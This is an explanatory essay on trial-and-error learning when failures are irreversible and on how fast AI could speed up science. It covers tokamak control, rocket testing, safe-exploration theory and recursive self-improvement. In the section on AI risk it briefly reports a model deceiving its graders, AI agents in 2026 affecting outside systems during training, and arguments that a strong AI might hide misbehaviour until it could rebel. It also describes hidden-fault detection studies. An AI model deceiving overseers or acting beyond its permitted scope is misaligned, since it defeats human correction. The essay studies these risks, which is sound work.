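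Testing long-run predictions on past experiments is difficult because few trials have followed people for 20 years, and the best known are already in current models' training data. By 2012, researchers had reported that Moving to Opportunity had no effect on earnings, so a model trained only on what they had written by then might well have predicted that it never would. A fairer test would be to record a model's predictions now for the children in the Seattle trial, though a child who moved at age four in 2019 will not turn 24 until 2039.

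## Fusion plasmas, rockets and AI: when a failed trial cannot be undone

If a housing experiment ends too early, a later government may still run a new one. Some failures, however, leave nothing to try again with. In fusion, how bad a mistake is depends partly on the size of the machine. Researchers who lose control of the plasma in a small experiment can usually make another the same day, but the same mistake in a large reactor could stop work for months.

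### Learning to hold a plasma

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. This takes a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from nuclei. A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring-shaped vessel and uses magnetic fields to keep it off the walls. TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 magnetic coils. A controller must keep adjusting the coils' voltages.

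Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but they tend to drift up or down, and the further they drift, the faster they move. In one TCV test the drift grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second, so a displacement of one millimetre would become 16 millimetres within two milliseconds if the controller did nothing. An untrained controller that tried random voltages, as AlphaZero tried random moves, would lose control of the plasma almost at once.

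Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained DeepMind's controller in a simulator:

1. The researchers express the goal as a reward, which is higher the closer the plasma's current, position and shape are to their targets.
2. Up to 5,000 copies of the simulator run in parallel. Each run starts from a state that TCV reached in an earlier experiment and lasts at most one simulated second. If the policy breaks a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the run ends with a large penalty.
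3. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate future reward, and the policy learns to choose voltages that the critic rates highly.
4. The finished policy runs on the real machine without further adjustment.

Training usually took one to three days. The policy reads about 90 measurements and sets the voltages 10,000 times a second. Each calculation has to finish within 50 microseconds, so the policy must be a small network. The critic can be larger and have a memory, because it never runs on the machine.

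To deal with the simulation gap, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between runs, much as OpenAI had varied the weight of its simulated cube. They also penalised the policy for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. For example, TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. The researchers penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to use higher voltages when it reversed a current.

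In the basic test, the researchers wanted the plasma's current to stay within 5,000 amperes of its target and its shape within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. A conventional controller still created each plasma before the learned policy took over. The tests can't show that losses of control are rare, because even ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

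The follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), acknowledged that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control, and tried to improve its accuracy and training time. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extended the approach to a mid-sized American tokamak. Its controllers reached their targets from the first discharge, without extra tuning. Control quality seemed to depend heavily on whether the simulator reproduced changes in the plasma's own properties as well as the magnetic fields. By October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cited related work for tokamaks in China and South Korea as well.

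### Larger reactors

A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma. The heat reaches the walls within thousandths of a second, and then the current collapses. The fusion reaction stops by itself, so a tokamak can't melt down the way a fission reactor can, but the disruption may damage the vessel.

The danger grows with size. A plasma twice as large in every direction, at the same pressure, holds eight times as much energy, but the wall that must absorb it has only four times the area. ITER, a tokamak under construction in France, should hold about 350 million joules of heat, as much energy as 80 kilograms of TNT. Its planned current is 15 million amperes, 100 times the 150,000 in the basic TCV test. The force on a conductor is proportional to the current, the magnetic field and the length, so the vessel must also withstand much larger forces. A collapsing current can accelerate a beam of electrons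 that burns into the wall, and this danger increases steeply with the current.

Repairs also take longer because fusion makes the inside of a reactor radioactive, so people have to work on it with remote-controlled tools. ITER's designers plan to fire frozen pellets into a failing plasma to spread the heat more evenly.

It would be better to prevent disruptions. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to an instability that often causes disruptions. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut a plasma down reliably. Programs can learn to recognise an approaching disruption from records of earlier ones, but a reactor that can survive only a few disruptions will supply few examples.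 Engineers will have to rely on smaller machines and simulations, both of which may behave differently from the reactor.

### Rockets built to be lost

Engineers often destroy a machine on purpose to find out what it can withstand. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 until they broke at 154% of the greatest load it expected in service. Nobody was on board, and the company could build more planes.

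SpaceX applies the same reasoning to whole flights. It builds Starship rockets in series, flies them without a crew and launches them over the sea. On the first full test flight, in April 2023, the rocket tumbled out of control and SpaceX lost it after about four minutes. The company had warned that failure was likely. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster with mechanical arms.

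NASA's Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight into space, so a similar failure would have killed them. After the Challenger accident killed seven people in 1986, no Shuttle flew for 32 months. Both programmes tested large rockets, but their designers made very different choices about how much to risk on a flight.

A failed test is most useful if the vehicle sends back its measurements before it breaks up and the damage stays within what the company planned to lose. SpaceX didn't fully keep the damage from its Starship tests within that limit. The first flight wrecked part of the launch pad, and the next took place seven months later. In January 2025, debris from another flight fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert. Budgeting for the loss of its own rocket doesn't make a company's tests an acceptable risk to the people below.

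The budget can also run out. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and by then the company was close to bankruptcy. If each launch had a 40% chance of success, a company that could afford only one would fail 60% of the time. If it could afford four, all of them would fail only 13% of the time. The extra launches would help even if the engineers learned nothing between them, and would help more if they learned from each failure.

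### A small risk many times over

If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, a learner's chance of surviving 100 trials is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%.

The learner needs a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per trial to have a 99% chance of surviving all 100 trials. By the rule of three, confirming a risk that low takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is not an option when the first failure ends the experiment.

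Average results can hide this danger. Suppose each successful trial makes a machine 2% more productive, but each trial has a 1% chance of destroying it. After 100 trials, the surviving machines are 7.2 times as productive as they were at the start. If destroyed machines count as zero, average productivity is still 2.7 times the starting level, although 63% of the machines are gone. Someone who owns a thousand machines might accept this, but someone who owns only one probably shouldn't.

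If every trial carries the same risk of ruin, ruin becomes practically certain over enough trials. A learner can avoid this only if the risk falls quickly. If the risk starts at 1% and halves after every trial, the chance of ever being ruined stays below 2%.

### When some mistakes are final

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which a learner has two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which, and pressing either is final. No method of learning by trial and error can guarantee a good result, however much computing it uses.

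Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that a learner can get from any situation to any other, a property called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that standard guarantees for exploration rely on this assumption and that most physical systems don't satisfy it. A crashed helicopter can't return to the air by itself the way a chess program can start another game after a loss. A beginner with a model helicopter therefore keeps it low enough at first to land safely if it is switched off.

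Moldovan and Abbeel turn this habit into a definition. A plan for exploring is safe at level *δ* if there is a way of returning for which

P(the learner gets back to its starting point) ≥ *δ*,

even if someone recalls it partway through. The probability includes the learner's uncertainty about the world. Suppose a rover considers entering a crater, and two maps are equally likely to be right. On one, the only way out is north, and on the other it is south. A wrong turn ends in deep sand. Both maps contain a way out, but the rover has to choose a direction without knowing which map is right, so its chance of returning is only 50%. At *δ* = 0.9, it should stay out.

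Checking whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check, though it rejects some safe plans. In simulations, including one of Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard methods.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related method that starts from places known to be safe and works outward. The learner must infer something about a place before going there, for instance that a slope is probably about as steep as the ground next to it. This inference fails if the ground drops abruptly into a cliff.

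### The price of trying everything

Some theorists ask for a learner that will eventually perform as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such a learner will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it permanently loses the ability to get itself destroyed. For a capable agent in the real world, this would be a severe loss. The theorem assumes that no strategy can earn nearly the maximum reward forever in the learner's actual environment.

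The proof starts with a learner that tries a course of action a hundred times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible world that looks exactly the same up to that point, but in which the 101st attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The learner would never become optimal in that world, but it must be guaranteed to become optimal in every possible world. So it can't give up any course of action for good, which means it must try each one infinitely often.

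If one of those courses has at least a chance *ε* of destroying the learner each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which falls towards zero, as in the calculation with 1% risks. The only escape is for the dangerous action to become unavailable.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to learners that never rule anything out. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, so he never found out for certain. An agent that weighs risks this way may at some point stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. It is then no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best policy, but the exploration needed for that guarantee was too dangerous to be worthwhile.

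Their own proposal, Mentee, is an idealised agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. It considers every computable environment, so a practical version would have to approximate it.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't require reasoning about every possible world. Their learner faces *T* decisions. At each one it can act by itself or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. If *μ<sub>t</sub>* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision *t*, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding it altogether is

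*μ*<sub>1</sub> × *μ*<sub>2</sub> × … × *μ<sub>T</sub>*.

The learner never observes these probabilities, because it can't tell from a safe journey how likely a crash was. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's chance. If those chances are 99% and 95%, the regret is 0.04.

Plaut and colleagues first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They construct a world with many separate regions, in which advice about one region reveals nothing about the next, so the learner must guess wherever it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many decisions the risks add up to near certainty.

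The positive result needs further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The learner must also be able to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about. And advice must carry over to similar situations:

|*μ*(*x*, advice for *x*) − *μ*(*x*, advice for *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

Suppose a doctor has advised an AI system about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a spot of 3.1 millimetres. If *L* is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing that advice for the new patient changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

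Under these assumptions, a fairly simple method works. The learner usually follows its best estimate of what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor to improve that estimate. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not already chosen when asked about a similar situation. It then makes few mistakes, all of them small. As *T* grows, both the regret and the share of decisions that need the mentor approach zero.

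The 2025 study extends this to worlds in which actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset the learner. The learner then also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows roughly as

*T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>.

Leaving out constants and other factors, the share of decisions that need a question is:

| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million decisions | 1 billion decisions |
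|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

These are upper limits, and a learner that started with existing data could probably ask much less. But TCV's controller reads about 90 measurements, so by this formula it would have to ask about almost everything. It also makes a decision every ten-thousandth of a second, which is too fast for a person to answer. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because reliably recognising an unfamiliar situation is an unsolved problem.

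The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot, but nobody has experience with an entirely new kind of reactor. The learner in this theory also can't learn from near misses, as people can. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who is more careful with food after a serious but survivable case of food poisoning.

### The value of waiting

Sometimes the best way to avoid an irreversible mistake is to wait and learn more. Suppose a permanent project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80. Waiting means losing 5, but it reveals which outcome the project would have.

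- Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45, because the owner cancels the project if the news is bad.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Even someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result should count the value of keeping the choice open.

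The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 40, because someone who has decided to wait can expect 45 with the information and 5 without it. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) relates this to a later measure by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which gives the net advantage of waiting over acting now. In the example that is 35, the 45 expected from waiting minus the 10 expected from acting now.

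Waiting makes sense only if it teaches us something useful. If the forecast is right only 75% of the time, waiting is worth 22.5, but if it is right less than about 61% of the time, acting at once is better. If only building the project can reveal the outcome, waiting loses 5.

Whether to wait also depends on how bad failure would be. If the owner could dismantle a failed project and lose 10 instead of 80, acting now would also be worth 45, so there would be no reason to wait. SpaceX similarly made failure less harmful by flying without a crew. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if a species dies out while a government studies how to protect it.

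### A single chance with advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity can't handle threats to its own survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. He thought people would have to foresee such a disaster and act before it happened.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a failed trial with a sufficiently powerful AI could not be undone. Developers can study and correct a system that is too weak to overpower humanity. But once a system is strong enough, their methods must work the first time, under conditions they have never been able to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. They consider good behaviour in a weak system poor evidence of how a strong one would behave,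 because the weak system's rebellion would have failed anyway.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the further claim that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can produce small versions of the problem in the laboratory, such as a model that deceives the people grading it, and try out remedies. He worries that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build something more powerful.

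The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. They think people will trust a system with important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, where a system that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

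The disagreement is partly about how many of the dangerous faults will show up early. Suppose advanced AI could fail catastrophically in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. If developers fix none of them, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60%. If eight show up in weaker systems and developers fix them, the chance rises to 90%. If only two show up and developers fix them, it rises to 66%. Fixing the same number of small failures could therefore be very reassuring or almost useless, depending on whether they have the same causes as the large ones.

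In 2026, AI agents under training or test affected outside systems, and developers paused some training. These incidents support Christiano's point that informative failures can come before a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that the lessons will carry over to more capable systems, which might fail in new ways or be better at hiding faults.

Researchers can test part of this directly. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If the second team keeps succeeding as models become more capable, researchers have more reason to trust the lessons from small failures. If it succeeds less often, a pause would be more useful, provided researchers use the time to find better tests.

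## How fast real-world capability can grow

Pausing AI development gives researchers more time for slow experiments. Most arguments about the pace of progress concern the opposite case, in which AI greatly speeds up thinking but not experiments.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967, for programs that can run only partly on several processors at once. If a share *f* of a project's time can't be shortened, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

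speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/*f*. This is Amdahl's law.

Suppose a project has twelve rounds, each with four months of thought and six months of experiments. It takes ten years, six of them spent on experiments, so *f* is 0.6. If AI thinks ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. If thought becomes instant, it takes six, a speed-up of only 1.67. But if better thinking also halves the number of rounds, the project takes three years. Amdahl's law still holds, but *f* was calculated from the old plan, which had twice as many experiments as the project needed.

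So the dispute is mostly about whether *f* is fixed. In the Ginkgo study, incubation took less than 5% of the six months. If it had been the only limit, the study could have run more than twenty times faster. The rest of the time went on work that people could reorganise or automate. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests drawing a pie chart of what delays each scientific problem, with separate slices for deep insight and for routine labour such as cleaning data. He argues that in many problems a lack of intelligence isn't the main cause of delay.

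Amdahl's law limits how much a single project can speed up, not how many projects can run at once. A country that starts ten times as many ten-year projects each year will eventually finish ten times as many, even if none of them gets any faster.

### Growth held back by the slowest task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) studied a similar limit for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. A version with two tasks shows the main idea. If people do a fixed amount of the slow task and machines do *b* times as much of the fast one as before, then

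output = (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The number *ρ* measures how well the fast task can replace the slow one. At *ρ* = −1 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. With *f* = 0.6, it gives:

| *ρ* | Output with 10 times as much of the fast task | With 1,000 times as much | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| −1 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| −0.5 | 1.89 | 2.66 | 2.78 |
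| 0.5 | 3.48 | 176 | none |

The last row applies to a chemist who can calculate a reaction instead of running it, while a doctor who has to wait to see whether patients survive is closer to the first row.

The slow share can also shrink. If *f* starts at 0.6 and researchers automate a tenth of the remaining slow work every year, the limit 1/*f* rises by about 11% a year and reaches 4.8 after ten years. In the economists' full model, this kind of automation can produce steady growth for a long time. Growth can become explosive under stronger conditions, for example if machines do all the work of producing new ideas.

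### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the share of work that depends on slow real-world experiments to shrink quickly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would still limit these models: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Missing data already limits particle physicists, for example, who have more theories than their accelerators can test.

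Amodei thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by developing tests on cells that replace experiments on animals. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

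- The same few people often make them, which suggests skill more than luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects are often small, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once.

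He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one, and Lockwood, who published a commentary on the essay, agrees.

CRISPR is a good example for Amodei, but researchers needed experiments during those 25 years, as well as an idea. No experiment showed that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and biologists then had to work out which molecules do the cutting. Better thinkers would still have needed those experiments, though they would probably have run them sooner.

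A tenfold speed-up of a single project also requires *f* to be at most 10%. Clinical trials and regulatory review now take 10.5 years on average, so a drug that AI designed at the start of Amodei's decade might not reach patients before the decade ends. His prediction is more plausible for discoveries than for finished treatments, unless trials become much shorter. He expects AI to help by improving the trial system and making some trials unnecessary.

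### Learning and adoption at the world's pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare the development of self-driving cars with AlphaZero's self-play. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. This process took more than two decades instead of the few hours AlphaZero needed, because safety limited how much the developers could expand the driving in each round.

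They also point out that much of what organisations know isn't written down. An AI system may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules can prevent it from combining what it learns. To go beyond existing knowledge in medicine or economics, it would need experiments on people, which they don't think societies should allow to expand rapidly.

Even a finished product takes time to spread. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and work around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, so they are better evidence of how adoption starts than of current use.

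A product can also pass its developer's tests and then fail in real use. The medical software company Epic sold a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

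Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as expecting it to hold for self-improving AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor still held similar views in 2026, when they published the essays *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Their account of adoption is strong for existing hospitals and government offices but weaker for new firms, which can organise their work around AI from the start. The limits on experiments also depend partly on what people are willing to do. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid treatments was so fast partly because hospitals joined quickly. Once developers have a self-driving system that works, they can copy it to thousands of cars, so expansion needn't be slow just because development took 20 years.

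Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more optimistic about learning from the world. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning. They argue that AI can't get far beyond human knowledge by imitating people, and that useful human data is running out. They propose that agents act over months or years and learn from measured results. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice.

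In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton cite AlphaProof as an early success. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. They accept that agents trained in simulators didn't repeat their success on open-ended problems in the real world. They think this can change because AI systems can now use ordinary software, including software that runs laboratory equipment or telescopes.

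The gain depends heavily on what the agent measures. If a sleep assistant has a million users and reviews its advice every week, it can complete 520 rounds in ten years, with seven million nights of data in each. An assistant that tries to prevent heart attacks has to wait years to learn whether its advice worked. If it used heart rhythm as a quicker reward, it might learn to prescribe a drug like encainide, which made patients' heartbeats more regular but killed many of them. Silver and Sutton suggest using users' feedback to correct a bad reward, but users can't report a harm that hasn't appeared yet.

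Sutton has since co-founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating its beliefs. If they are right, AI will always need real trials, however good its models become.

### Robots that build laboratories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could expand the physical economy. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would build factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates that such a system could double about once a year with present physical technology and AI doing all the thinking.

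Ten doublings would turn 100 automated laboratories into about 100,000. Trials would become much more plentiful, and probably cheaper, since robots would do the building and repairs. This growth is also the strongest reply to the argument that robots learn slowly because there are so few of them.

Robots can multiply only as fast as the slowest essential step in making them allows. If robots could make almost everything they need within a year, but a new chip factory took three years, the system would eventually double every three years. Ten years of growth would then multiply it by 10 instead of 1,000. Mines, power stations and building permits could cause similar delays. A thousand times as many laboratories could grow a thousand times as many cell cultures, but each culture would still take just as long.

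### Four ways to shorten the experiments

More laboratories can save time if researchers run trials in parallel instead of in sequence. Suppose the ten-year project is a search for the right one of 4,096 doses of a chemical, and each trial shows only whether a dose is too low. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes twelve rounds. With more trials in each round, the search needs fewer:

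| Rounds | Trials per round | Total trials | Time at six months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 6 years |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 3 years |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 2 years |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 63 | 126 | 1 year |
| 1 | 4,095 | 4,095 | 6 months |

At first, halving the time requires only 50% more trials, but going from one year to six months requires more than 30 times as many. A field that now runs its trials one at a time could therefore probably become much faster with a modest increase in trials. This works only if researchers can plan a whole round in advance and have enough to test on, so it doesn't help with a multi-stage synthesis or a disease that only 50 people have.

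Researchers can also choose better trials. If reasoning can reliably narrow the 4,096 doses to 64, six trials are enough, and the project again takes three years, but without extra laboratories. Six is the minimum for 64 equally likely doses because each result is only yes or no. If the right dose isn't among the 64, the six trials will lead to a wrong answer, which will go unnoticed unless somebody checks it.

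Anandkumar, who develops AI methods for science, considers experiments the bottleneck in discovery. Proposing more ideas doesn't by itself help scientists choose better ones, and she compares it to making the haystack bigger when looking for a needle. She thinks AI can help most by reducing the need for experiments, using models that simulate physics in detail at every scale.

If such a simulation could replace half of the project's rounds, it would save three years. But for a new material or a poorly understood disease, researchers would first need experiments to check the simulation, so it would mostly save time on later projects similar enough to use it.

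Faster procedures can shorten each round. A measurement that worked as well for lung scarring as virus levels do for HIV would save years, but someone would first have to show that it predicts how patients fare. If that took five years, half of Amodei's decade would pass before the first drug benefited. The benefit afterwards could be very large, so forecasts for five years and for thirty can reasonably differ.

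Together, these methods could make some projects ten times faster. If thinking took no time, and the ten-year project needed half as many rounds, each lasting two months instead of six, it would take one year. A search for a better protein recipe might well speed up that much. But if patients must take a drug for 52 weeks before anyone can judge it, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless researchers find a reliable early measurement.

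### Feedback loops in AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, its skill at planning and running experiments could also grow much faster than it does now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. This requires better AI to improve research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

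They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Algorithms get roughly three times better each year and research effort roughly triples, so the return is about 1. An estimate based on Epoch's data gives 6.5 for the last term. Each extra point therefore has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

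Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Researchers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is an estimated productivity gain of 4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1, or 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. To reach 15% per point, the researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

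The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, counting all stages of training. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be only 4%. They also believe that the gain per point is rising. In a separate note (METR, 2026), two of the researchers call the calculation very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

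AI research also involves slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas, researchers may need far more computers to test them. An acceleration could also stop after a while. For example, AI can at most double the speed of code that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency.

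For other sciences, a more important possibility is that AI gets better only at some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate soon on tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as software and mathematics, where it is already fast. AI could then improve its own code very quickly without becoming much better at managing a clinical trial. But it might also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. That would help laboratories more than faster programming, because they could learn more from each experiment.

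*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large in the next generation of AI, the total effect levels off at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. If the number is 1.1, the improvements keep growing. Progress can be fast even with a number below 1, for example because companies buy more computers, and a number above 1 may be hard to notice at first. We therefore can't tell from the recent speed of progress whether the number is above 1.

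Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (infinite growth) within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet for experiments on people, because AI can plan and analyse them but still has to wait for the participants.

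### Fast tasks and slow output

Evidence from firms already shows large gains on some tasks but small gains in output. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers figures Anthropic published about its own work. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and each person now produces about eight times as much code.

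Gains in overall productivity seem smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

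Amdahl's law can explain part of the difference. If programmers spend a quarter of their time writing code and do it eight times faster, they become 28% more productive. If programmers do a tenth of a firm's work, the whole firm becomes about 2% more productive. But the surveys also cover very different people, and many of the executives' firms probably used AI little during those three years. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, either. So it would be a mistake to infer gains in output from gains on single tasks, though the figures don't show that gains in output will stay small.

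The best sign that AI is speeding up experimental science would be projects needing fewer or shorter rounds of experiments. Faster analysis alone would not shorten the wait for results. At Insilico, AI seems to have saved at least a year in designing each drug, but patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial must still take it for a year.
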